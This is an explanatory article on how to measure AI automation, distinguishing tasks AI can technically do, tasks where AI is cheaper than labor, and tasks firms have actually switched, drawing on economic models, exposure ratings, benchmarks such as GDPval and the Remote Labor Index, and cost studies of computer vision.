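# When Is a Task Automated? What AI Can Do, What Is Cheaper with AI, and What Firms Have Switched to AI

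## Three meanings of an automated task

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Economists divide jobs into tasks, and researchers who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often state its progress as a percentage of those tasks, such as "AI automates 20% of tasks." This statement has three common meanings: AI is able to do a fifth of tasks, using AI for a fifth of tasks costs less than paying people, or firms have switched to AI for a fifth of tasks. The three percentages can differ widely, even in the same economy at the same time.

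A task is *technically automatable* if AI can do it to the required standard, whatever it costs. It is *economically automatable* if AI can do it to that standard at a lower total cost than labor, counting computing, building the software, checking the output and repairing mistakes. A task is *deployed* once firms have moved it, or a stated part of it, from people to AI. The technical, economic and deployed shares are the fractions of tasks that meet each definition.

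People who quote these figures easily confuse them. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI systems can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. They counted a skill as automatable if tools exist that a language model, an AI system trained on text, can use to do the work. The index does not compare costs, and they say it does not predict job losses or the pace of adoption. Yet Smith (2025), in the Fortune news story *MIT report*, presented this technical estimate as an economic one, telling readers that the research covers jobs where AI costs no more than human labor.

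The Iceberg paper's smaller figure, 2.2% of wages, is also a technical share, but it counts only computing and technology occupations, where adoption has concentrated so far. It can be mistaken for a deployed share.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) compares costs and finds that individual firms would gain by automating tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for work within reach of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The similar 11.7% figure is a share of all wages, a much larger pool, and it counts the tasks AI can technically do, whether or not automating them would save money.

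### Tasks, cognitive tasks and weights

A task is a unit of work that a person, a machine or an AI system could do, and a job is a set of tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* illustrates the difference with radiology. Radiologists detect abnormalities in scans, check them against patients' histories, judge their urgency, share the results and sign the reports. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products with US regulatory clearance. AI has taken over parts of some tasks, but people still do the rest of the job, and radiologists are in short supply.

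Most US studies draw their tasks from O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes about 18,800 tasks in roughly a thousand occupations. Forecasts of advanced AI usually cover only cognitive tasks. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defines these as any part of the workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding each movement of the wrench, but not the movement itself. Davidson counts a task toward his "20% of cognitive tasks" if it is "readily" automatable, meaning that firms would both profit from the switch and be able to finish it within a year if they made it a priority.

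A plain count treats stapling and surgery as equally important, so researchers usually weight tasks by what they are worth. Davidson weights them by their economic value in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labor, so AI that automated 20% of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025) weights tasks by hours instead. Existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US working hours, a figure McKinsey describes as technical potential and not a forecast of job losses.

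The 57% and the 11.7% are both technical shares. They differ partly because Chopra and colleagues left out physical robots and counted only AI tools already in production. Weighting by wages may also explain some of the gap. Wages allow comparison across occupations, but, as Chopra and colleagues concede, an occupation's average hides the difference between its easily automated tasks and the ones that still need a person.

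### The two-threshold model

Economic models of automation have separated what machines can do from what is cheaper since Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). That paper models inventions that save labor but require more capital, and in the model only countries with high productivity adopt them. A later paper by Zeira, *Machines as Engines of Growth*, explains that where wages are low, buying the machine is unprofitable, so producers keep using labor. The same task can therefore be economical to automate in Switzerland but not in Bangladesh. The rating prompt in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) applies this idea task by task. A task counts only if, in a named country, current technology is good enough and cheap enough that typical employers would cut human labor on a real share of the task's core. AI that merely helps the worker does not count.

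*The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2016, published in a journal in 2018) presents a model that contains Zeira's as a special case. In the model, all tasks lie along a line, ordered from those where people have the least advantage over machines to those where they have the most, and each task has a position *i*. With existing technology, machines can do every task up to a point *I*, and only people can do the tasks beyond it.

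Cost supplies another point on the line. Let *W* be the wage, *R* the price of renting a machine, and γ(*i*) the amount of task *i* that a worker produces in an hour, which rises along the line. Leaving aside an input that every task needs whoever does it, a unit of task *i* costs *R* with a machine and *W*/γ(*i*) with labor. The two costs are equal at the task *Ĩ* (read "I-tilde") where

γ(*Ĩ*) = *W*/*R*.

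Machines are cheaper below *Ĩ* and people are cheaper above it. A firm gives a task to a machine only if the machine can do it and is cheaper, so machine work ends at the lower of the two points:

*I*\* = min{*I*, *Ĩ*}.

In the terms above, *I* marks the technical share and *I*\* the economic share.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the two limits. Tasks run from position 0 (the easiest) to position 1 (the hardest). A machine costs $20 per unit of output in every task. Workers earn $30 an hour, and their hourly output rises evenly from 1 unit at position 0 to 2 units at position 1. Labor therefore costs $30 per unit at position 0, $20 at 0.5 and $15 at 1, so *Ĩ* is 0.5. If technology reaches *I* = 0.7, machines do the tasks up to 0.5, and people still do those from 0.5 to 0.7 even though machines could. If the wage rises to $36, *Ĩ* moves to 0.8, past the limit of the technology,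 and machines do every task up to 0.7.

Whether a technical advance matters depends on whether technology or cost limits automation. If technology is the limit, a rise in *I* raises output, moves more tasks to machines, and lowers both employment and labor's share of income. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that if cost is the limit, a rise in *I* has no effect on output, wages or the division of work. Real AI advances are seldom this simple, because a new model often does new tasks and also does old ones more cheaply, which moves both limits.

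Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms are easy to misquote. They call a task "technologically automated" as soon as capital can produce it, even if people still do all of it. They use "automation" on its own for a rise in *I*, and "equilibrium automation" for *I*\*, which marks how far machines are actually used.

Three simplifications in the model affect the definition of the economic share. First, the model gives each task wholly to a machine or wholly to people, whereas Li and colleagues find that splitting a task between them is often cheapest. Second, it compares the costs firms face, which can differ from the costs to society. When labor-market frictions hold the wage above what workers' time is worth elsewhere, firms automate some tasks that would be better left to people from society's point of view. Third, the model uses a fixed list of tasks, but new tasks appear over time. US employment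 grew by 17.5% between 1980 and 2007, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of that to the extra growth of occupations with new job titles. Davidson's 2020 weights also keep the list fixed, which makes percentages comparable over time but leaves out work that did not exist in 2020.

### Why deployment needs a date

In the two-threshold model, firms use a machine as soon as it is the cheaper option. Actual firms need time to connect the AI system to their existing software, test its output, settle who is liable for its mistakes and reorganize the people around it. The adoption lag is the interval between a task becoming economically automatable and firms switching it to AI. Because of this lag, *I* and *Ĩ* alone don't determine the deployed share. Two economies with identical technology and prices will have different deployed shares if one reached those prices three years earlier.

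A formal model therefore needs a quantity that depends on time. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a study of how rapid AI adoption could cause a recession, multiplies the technically automatable share of tasks by the fraction of those tasks that firms have automated by a given date. With long-run values of 60% and 80%, the product is 48%. Firms in the model also compare the cost of AI with the wage, but that comparison does not enter the product directly. The adoption fraction has to account for both the tasks that firms will switch later and the tasks that are not worth switching, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap between automatable and automated tasks would close with time alone.

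Deployment also comes in degrees. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a representative sample of US workers and described their use of generative AI as "widespread but shallow". It reaches many occupations and tasks, but in most of those tasks fewer than half of the workers use it. Workers can also use AI for a task without handing the task over to it. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, distinguish four nested layers, none of which is cost: what AI can do, what available tools offer, what workers use, and what workers have delegated by building AI into a routine.

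Lee and colleagues studied delegation to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work, by comparing O\*NET tasks with about 888,000 public files of instructions people had written for such agents. The pattern of matches was closer to measures of AI's technical ability than to records of chatbot use, but matches dropped off in the best-paid and most educated occupations. They conclude that technical feasibility is necessary but not sufficient for adoption. The people who publish such files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, so part of this drop may reflect who shares files rather than who delegates work.

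### An economy of ten tasks

An invented economy has ten tasks and a total wage bill of $100 billion a year, so each $1 billion is one percent of the bill. The cost of doing a task with AI covers all expenses, including the pay of the people who check the output.

| | Task | Wages if people do it ($bn a year) | Cost with AI ($bn a year) | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribing recordings | 4 | 1 | AI |
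| 2 | Sorting customers' emails | 6 | 2 | AI |
| 3 | Translating manuals | 5 | 2 | People |
| 4 | Processing invoices | 9 | 5 | People |
| 5 | Writing product descriptions | 6 | 7 | AI |
| 6 | Reviewing routine contracts | 15 | 20 | People |
| 7 | Planning factory schedules | 12 | AI cannot do it | People |
| 8 | Negotiating with suppliers | 13 | AI cannot do it | People |
| 9 | Repairing machines | 14 | AI cannot do it | People |
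| 10 | Nursing | 16 | AI cannot do it | People |

AI can do tasks 1 to 6, so the technical share is 60% by count. Those tasks pay 4 + 6 + 5 + 9 + 6 + 15 = $45 billion, so the technical share is 45% by wage value. AI is cheaper than labor only in tasks 1 to 4, so the economic share is 40% by count and 24% by value. Firms have switched tasks 1, 2 and 5 to AI, so the deployed share is 30% by count and 16% by value. A headline writer could accurately report that AI automates 60% or 16% of the work in this economy, depending on the meaning of "automates" and on whether the share is measured by count or by value.

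The value-weighted shares are lower because the tasks AI can do happen to be mostly small. If AI could do the last six tasks on the list instead of the first six, the technical share would still be 60% by count but 76% by value. If firms had moved only half of the product descriptions to AI, that task would count as half a task, and the deployed share would be 25% by count and 13% by value.

Four events, each starting from the same economy, change the shares separately. Each cell gives the share of tasks by count and then by wage value, using the original wages as weights.

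| Event | Technical | Economic | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% / 45% | 40% / 24% | 30% / 16% |
| A better model can plan factory schedules, for $18bn | 70% / 57% | 40% / 24% | 30% / 16% |
| The cost of AI falls by 30% in every task | 60% / 45% | 60% / 45% | 30% / 16% |
| Contract reviewers' pay rises by 40% | 60% / 45% | 50% / 39% | 30% / 16% |
| Firms finish connecting AI to their invoice software | 60% / 45% | 40% / 24% | 40% / 25% |

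The better model adds a task that AI can do, but people still do it more cheaply, so firms have no reason to change anything. This is Acemoglu and Restrepo's case of a rise in *I* when cost limits automation. The price cut lowers the cost of using AI to $4.9 billion for product descriptions and $14 billion for contract review, both below the wage bill. The economic share then equals the technical share, and further price cuts can't raise it until AI can do more tasks.

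The pay rise lifts the wages for contract review from $15 billion to $21 billion, above the $20 billion that AI costs. It also changes the weights. With the new total of $106 billion, the technical share becomes 48% and the deployed share 15%, even though AI can do the same tasks as before and no firm has switched any tasks to AI. Using weights from a fixed year keeps pay changes from altering these shares.

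The deployed share cannot exceed the technical share, because a task counts as deployed only if AI does it to the required standard. If a firm uses AI that falls short of that standard, it will either bring people back to redo the work or find that customers accept the lower quality. If customers accept it, the required standard was lower than the firm thought, and the task was in the technical share all along. The measured deployed share can still exceed the measured technical share when the two come from different years, such as a 2023 rating of what AI could do and a 2026 usage survey.

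The deployed share can exceed the economic share. Once the invoice software is running, the deployed share by value is 25% and the economic share is 24%. The difference comes from product descriptions, which cost $7 billion with AI and $6 billion with people. Suppose the AI vendor charges an introductory price of $5 billion and its investors cover the other $2 billion. Switching is then sensible for each customer because it saves money, but the economy as a whole spends more than before. Firms may also pay extra to learn how a new technology works, or underestimate the cost of checking its output. If the price of AI rises after firms switch, they may take as long to switch back as they took to switch.

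Some evidence suggests that price is a weak predictor of early deployment. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, examined how businesses use Claude in their own software through its API and called that use "surprisingly price-insensitive". The finding covers only tasks that customers had already chosen to give to Claude. If AI is far cheaper than labor for most of those tasks, a moderate difference in price would change few decisions, so firms could seem to ignore price even if they used AI only where it was cheaper than labor.

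## Tests and ratings of what AI can do

Researchers estimate the technical share in two ways. Some ask people or AI models to read descriptions of tasks and rate how fully AI could do them. Others test AI on real work and judge what it produces. Ratings can cover every occupation, but the raters never see AI attempt the tasks. Tests record what AI actually did, but only on the few hundred pieces of work that someone had the time and money to prepare.

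### Rating task descriptions

The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a few months after ChatGPT. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each O\*NET task, with no loss of quality. A task was directly exposed if the model alone could do this. If the model would need extra software built around it, the task counted as half exposed in the main results.

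By this measure, about 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% had at least half affected. Both figures are shares of workers, not tasks. A task counts as affected even if a person still does it, only faster, so a clerk whose tasks were all affected might keep all of them. The measure doesn't include cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* treats the figures as estimates of technical feasibility and criticizes much of the economics literature for ignoring economic feasibility. Eloundou and colleagues rated the models of early 2023, so their figures are now a historical baseline.

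Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, separate ability from practical constraints. They had an AI model split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into about 99,000 subtasks, each with a share of the task's time. Three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then answered three questions about every subtask:

- *A*: What percentage of the time could AI save?
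- *B*: Could AI complete the subtask alone to a professional standard, with at most a brief check by a person?
- *C*: Does a person keep an advantage, because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or hard-to-explain expertise?

Averaging the answers over a task's subtasks, weighted by time, gives three numbers from 0 to 100. The task's exposure score is

*E* = [*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)] / 3.

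The raters answered *A* and *B* twice. Their technical answer assumes ideal deployment, with no barriers of cost, regulation or organization. Their feasible answer is what the median employer in that occupation could realistically get, given the expense of installing and running AI, the rules of the profession and the employer's own data systems. They did this for four generations of AI, with these average scores:

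| Generation of AI | Technical score | Feasible score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | 16.1 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Chatbots | 36.1 | 25.5 | 10.6 |
| Reasoning models | 46.6 | 35.0 | 11.6 |
| AI agents | 55.4 | 43.6 | 11.8 |

The gap has grown in points but shrunk as a share of the technical score, from about a third to about a fifth. It also understates how much the raters marked down *A* and *B*, because they answered *C* only once and the same answer counts in both scores. For *A* and *B* alone, the average gap for AI agents is about 18 points (11.8 × 3/2).

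The feasible score is an index of exposure, so 43.6 does not mean that employers could profitably automate 43.6% of tasks. The raters also lowered the score to account for regulation and employers' lack of technical staff, which can delay a switch that would already save money. The score therefore mixes cost with some of the causes of the adoption lag. The gap between the technical and feasible scores could not have been negative, because the raters were instructed to start from the technical answer and adjust it downward.

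How high the scores are depends heavily on which model does the rating and how. Dominski and colleagues also tried a fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave AI agents an average feasible score of 27.3, compared with 47.1 from Claude Haiku 4.5. When they asked Claude to judge each task as a whole instead of subtask by subtask, its average fell from 47.1 to 32.6. Both differences are larger than the 11.8-point gap between the technical and feasible scores. Rankings are much steadier, with a correlation of 0.97 across tasks between the technical and feasible scores for agents. These ratings are therefore better evidence of which tasks are more exposed than of what fraction AI can do.

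The ratings for tax preparation show another weakness. Claude judged that reasoning models could complete none of the six subtasks of preparing a return alone, but that agents could complete four of them, which take up 80% of the time. Its estimate of the time saved rose only from 48% to 55%. The raters worked from written descriptions of each generation, in which a person must drive the workflow with reasoning models but supervises agents. Much of the jump from 0% to 80% probably comes from that wording. The answers also aren't very consistent. Claude judged that an agent could enter a client's data without help, yet put the time saved on data entry at only 70%.

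The *Global Automation Atlas* used an AI model to rate 18,797 tasks in 124 countries, with a single verdict on each task in each country that already took cost into account. The share of tasks that passed ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. A task fails if machines cannot do it or if they cost too much for local employers, and the verdict does not show which. Comparing countries helps separate the two reasons, since the same technology exists for all of them. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the verdicts concerned tasks that pass in the United States but fail locally, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries.

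Low wages would explain much of that difference, as in Zeira's model, but they cannot explain why China ranks above richer countries. The rater's written reasons include other conditions, such as whether firms already have machinery, digital records and connected systems. The Atlas also counts every kind of automation, including robots and simple rule-based software, so China's 61.6% is not the share of tasks that AI could take over. AI is central to about 35% of the passing tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest.

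### Giving AI the work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe a test they built at OpenAI. They chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy and recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product the professional made, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. These products took about seven hours to make on average. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the AI's product with the professional's, without being told which was which, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The blinding was imperfect because Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name.

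In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6% of 220 tasks. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

Later announcements stopped comparing AI with people on these tasks. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave only the results of GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, contain no GDPval score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the models' work, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 266 points means the judges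 would prefer its work to the DeepSeek model's about 82% of the time. The rating does not show how often they would prefer its work to a professional's.

Newer models do not always rate higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have rated lower because it stopped working sooner.

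The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers nearly 29 hours on average. Evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as finished work. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is more useful for comparing test designs than for describing AI at the end of 2026. The pass rate doesn't account for cost, but Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how much the total cost of the projects would fall if AI did those it could complete acceptably for less than the freelancer.

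METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded or estimated how long skilled people need for each. They then ran AI agents on the tasks and fitted a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however much time and money the model uses. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace a figure is badly out of date within a year, and forecasters use the trend more than any single value.

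### Why the results differ

In October 2025 the best AI matched or beat professionals on nearly half of the GDPval tasks but satisfied the Remote Labor Index's evaluators on one project in forty. Both teams used the kind of work people are paid to do and tested some of the strongest models of the time. Most of the difference in results probably comes from how they chose and judged the work.

The freelance projects were about four times as long as the GDPval tasks, and many called for drawings, 3D models or video. Within GDPval, AI won most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. METR's choice of software tasks favors AI, which is unusually good at programming, and a computer can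 check much of the output.

Test instructions are usually more complete than instructions at work. A GDPval request contains everything the AI needs, whereas employees often spend much of their time finding out what the boss or client wants and where the information is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their requests to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Raters of O\*NET tasks also lack context. They get one sentence per task and have to imagine the circumstances, and a rater who pictures a tidy office with complete records will give a higher score.

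Test results also depend on how a team sets up the AI, so a failure may reflect the setup as well as the model. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate five percentage points by telling it to check its work carefully and having a second copy of the model choose the best of four attempts.

Scores depend heavily on how partial credit is given. An exposure rating gives a task credit for every percentage point of time saved. A GDPval comparison gives full credit for a tie and none for a loss, even if the losing product was good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the products with which GPT-5 had lost, and the most common verdict was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the verdicts were bad or catastrophic, and about 3% were catastrophic, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation of fraud. The Remote Labor Index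 gives no credit for work that a client would send back. The strictest scoring requires an answer to meet every criterion. On a test of reasoning over professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra did this on only 31% of its attempts.

Tests with the same name can give very different scores. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% in OpenAI's results and 60% in Artificial Analysis's implementation.

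The last difference is reliability. A 50% time horizon describes tasks on which AI fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would tolerate without checking every result. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter, because the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Errors also accumulate over a job with many steps. If an agent does each step correctly 95% of the time and never notices its own mistakes, it completes a ten-step job without error only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is 90%.

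An average score doesn't show how a model's failures are spread across tasks. A model that scores 85% might always succeed on 85% of tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might succeed 85% of the time on every task. In the first case, a firm could give the model most of the work and leave the rest to people. In the second, the firm would have to check everything, because any output could be wrong.

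### What a pass shows about the three shares

A pass is good evidence that AI can do a task to the test's standard, given the test's instructions and files. It counts toward the technical share if that standard matches what customers or employers require, but the test's standard may be higher or lower than theirs. A report slightly worse than an expert's may be adequate for a routine meeting. In medicine, work that beats an expert's in most comparisons may still be inadequate, because one dangerous mistake can outweigh many good results.

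A pass rate is not a technical share. The 44 GDPval occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, or about 29% of the US wage total implied by Chopra and colleagues' figures. If the test's tasks represented all the work in those occupations, a score of 84.9% would cover only about a quarter of US wages. But the test leaves out meetings, physical work and much else, and AI can do some of the omitted tasks, so this calculation does not estimate the actual share.

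When AI passes a test on a task, the costs must still be added up to tell whether the task belongs in the economic share. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of AI work in GDPval, more than a quarter of the time needed to do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5's cost advantage fell from 474 times to about 1.2 times once they counted the cost of this review and of redoing rejected work. If AI fails to meet the required standard, the task is outside the economic share, although AI may still save money by doing part of it.

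A test result doesn't show whether firms have switched to AI, but ratings give a hint about where people use it. Dominski and colleagues compared their feasible scores for 141 occupations with the survey by Bick and colleagues, which measures use rather than deployment. The rise in an occupation's score from the years before generative AI to the arrival of AI agents explains about half of the variation in how many of its workers use generative AI on the job.

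## Cost studies: when AI is cheaper than labor

A firm that knows AI can do a task still has to work out whether switching would save money. The costs of running the AI, checking its output and fixing its mistakes grow with the amount of work. Building the system and connecting it to the firm's software costs about the same for a thousand cases as for a million, so the setup cost per case falls as volume rises.

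### The comparison a firm makes

Let *w* be the labor cost of one case. With AI, the same case costs *r* to run (retries included), *c* to check and *e* in extra errors, meaning the cost of AI's mistakes beyond those people would have made. The firm also pays *F* a year for setup and upkeep and handles *n* cases a year. AI is cheaper if

*r* + *c* + *e* + *F*/*n* < *w*.

The break-even volume is *n* = *F*/(*w* − *r* − *c* − *e*). If running, checking and errors cost at least as much per task as the labor, AI is not cheaper at any volume.

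In an invented example, a manufacturer pays people $30 an hour to decide warranty claims. Each claim takes 12 minutes, which costs $6. AI could decide a claim for $0.50, plus $1.50 for a person to spend three minutes checking the decision. The AI would also wrongly approve one extra claim in a hundred, at $100 each, which adds an average of $1 per claim. Setup and upkeep would cost $90,000 a year.

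| Cost per claim | 10,000 claims a year | 100,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Running the AI | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Checking | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Extra errors | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Setup and upkeep | $9.00 | $0.90 |
| Total with AI | $12.00 | $3.90 |
| Total with people | $6.00 | $6.00 |

Switching would double the small manufacturer's costs and cut the large one's by 35%. The break-even volume is 30,000 claims a year. It would fall only to about 26,000 if computing were free, but to 24,000 if checking time were halved and to 15,000 if setup and upkeep were halved. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, many companies focus on the price of computing because it is the most visible expense, but they would gain more by redesigning the work so that people have less to review. McKinsey sells that kind of advice, but the break-even figures here support the same conclusion.

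Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare the cost of doing a task with and without AI when the task takes a person one hour. With AI, the task needs computing and *v* hours of human review and correction. The firm switches if the computing costs less than (1 − *v*) times the hourly wage. When review takes 0.4 hours, computing has to cost less than 60% of the hourly wage. When review takes a full hour, people keep the task even if computing is free. In their model, the price of computing rises as more firms use it, so each firm that switches makes switching slightly less attractive to the others. The main version of the model leaves out setup costs because it assumes the firm already has the infrastructure.

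A test score is a poor guide to *v*. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents for workplace tasks, describes a finding that agents of similar accuracy may need different amounts of human checking to meet the same standard. If the warranty decisions took six minutes to check instead of three, the break-even volume would double to 60,000 claims. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of what agents cost to run, notes that a cheaper AI can also raise the total cost if it creates more rework. If the manufacturer switched to a model that cost $0.10 a claim instead of $0.50, but each decision took an extra minute to check, it would save $0.40 a claim on the model and spend $0.50 more on checking.

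### Estimating the economic share for computer vision

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues made this comparison for the work in US businesses that computer vision might do. They began with O\*NET, whose task descriptions often combine several activities. One, for example, covers both operating diagnostic equipment and interpreting the images, but only the interpreting is a vision task. After splitting the descriptions and reading about 1,900 candidates by hand, they identified 414 vision tasks that people do in non-farm businesses.

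Next they surveyed people who knew the work, with an average of nine answers per task. They asked how accurate a worker has to be and what it would cost to collect more training examples. They used the answers to set the accuracy the AI had to reach, which was that of the least accurate worker an employer would still consider fit for the job.

They then estimated the cost of a system that met the standard. They assumed that a firm would fine-tune an existing image model, which means training it further on examples of the firm's own work. The cost of data and training rises steeply with the required accuracy. They priced computing at 34 cents an hour, and a chip can classify about 50 million images in that time, so running costs are tiny. Engineering costs $1,765,000 for a six-month build and $242,840 a year for maintenance, figures they took from a case study of a single forecasting project.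 Over the system's five-year life, with later costs discounted at 5% a year, engineering alone comes to about $2.9 million.

Finally, for firms of every size, they compared the system's five-year cost with what the firm would pay people for the same work. In their example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000, and checking ingredient quality makes up about 6% of their work. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. At the same pay, a bakery would need roughly 220 bakers to recover the engineering cost, before paying for data or training.

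Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses. Firms would save money by automating vision tasks worth about 0.4% of pay, or 23% of the vision total before rounding. The 23% covers only vision work, although the economist Daron Acemoglu later used it in a model of AI in the whole economy. The median employee's firm would save money by automating almost none of its vision tasks, and even a firm with 5,000 employees would save money on less than a tenth of its vision work.

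Svanberg and colleagues also changed their cost assumptions one at a time. No single change, such as much cheaper engineering or data, raised the share of vision-task pay going to tasks that AI could do more cheaply above 33%. If AI's work were worth twice as much as a worker's, the share would be 30%. It rose to 49% in a "bare-bones" version with free data and computing and a small team that cost $165,000 to build the system and $122,840 a year to maintain it. About half of the pay for vision tasks is in jobs and firms where the task is too small to justify even a few engineers.

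Also, because tasks vary so much in size, the share worth automating rises slowly as AI gets cheaper. Each tenfold fall in cost adds roughly the same number of percentage points to that share. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if system costs fell by 20% a year, vision tasks would take decades to become economical for individual firms to automate.

The 23% estimate is less certain than these checks suggest. About 40% of the tasks need accuracy above 95%, which is beyond the range of the data used to estimate the cost curve, so Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate. The survey relied on workers' impressions of their own error rates, which few workers track. The engineering cost estimate came from one project that did not involve images.

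### Choosing how much to automate

Svanberg and colleagues treated each task as done wholly by AI or wholly by people. Li and colleagues, an overlapping team, let firms choose how accurate a system to build. A firm can save money by building a less accurate system and keeping workers to finish what it cannot do. Li's team studied 420 vision tasks and surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the work.

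Let *W* be the labor cost of a task and δ the fraction of it that depends on vision. A system of accuracy *a* saves a fraction *r*(*a*) of the vision work (this *r* is not the running cost above) and costs κ(*a*) for the firm's volume of work. The total cost of the task is

*W* × [1 − δ*r*(*a*)] + κ(*a*).

The firm chooses the accuracy that minimizes this total. More accuracy saves more labor, but each gain costs more than the last. Partial automation is cheapest if an extra dollar spent on accuracy starts to save less than a dollar of labor before the system is good enough to work alone.

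To estimate *r*(*a*), Li and colleagues measured how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a radiologist has to choose among eight equally likely diagnoses, which takes three yes-or-no decisions. If AI narrows the choice to two, one decision is left, so AI has done two thirds of the work. Li and colleagues then trained an image model in 80 settings to measure how much more data, longer training and larger models improve accuracy. For a choice between two categories, a small system saves 80% of the vision work and a much larger one saves 91%. For a choice among 500 categories, the figures are 35% and 75%.

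Li and colleagues found that when firms build their own systems, 10.8% of vision work, measured by pay, is worth automating, 8.4% partially and 2.4% fully. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are very small.

Complex tasks favor partial automation. When firms in the same industry share a system, vision AI could profitably take over about 24% of airport security screeners' work, nearly all through full automation, because most of their inspections involve only a few categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on vision tasks such as identifying species, which involves choosing among about 250 categories. AI could profitably save less than half of that time, all through partial automation.

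The assumption that human effort shrinks in proportion to uncertainty is a weak point because it comes largely from laboratory experiments on reaction times. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of two diagnoses still has to open the scan, study it and decide whether to trust the list. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which showing radiologists AI predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate. The estimated savings from partial automation are therefore probably too high.

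They also conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not merely a step toward full automation. This depends heavily on how widely firms share systems. Their results support it for firms that build their own systems, but if the whole economy shared one system for each task, full automation would account for 95.8% of the pay for vision work.

### Why the two estimates differ

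Li and colleagues got 11% rather than 23% because they counted smaller savings and higher costs, not because AI became less economical between 2024 and 2026. Both teams used the same list of vision tasks and the same engineering case study, and Li and colleagues did their main survey in late 2023. Partial automation cannot explain the drop, since an extra option can only make more tasks worth automating.

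Svanberg and colleagues counted all the pay for a vision task as potential savings, while Li and colleagues counted only the part that depends on sight. A truck driver inspecting a vehicle, for example, also listens to the engine and feels the tires, which a camera can't do. Li and colleagues also left pay for the parts that don't depend on sight out of the total, so the narrower count doesn't by itself lower the percentage. But it leaves less money to cover the setup cost, so some tasks are no longer worth automating.

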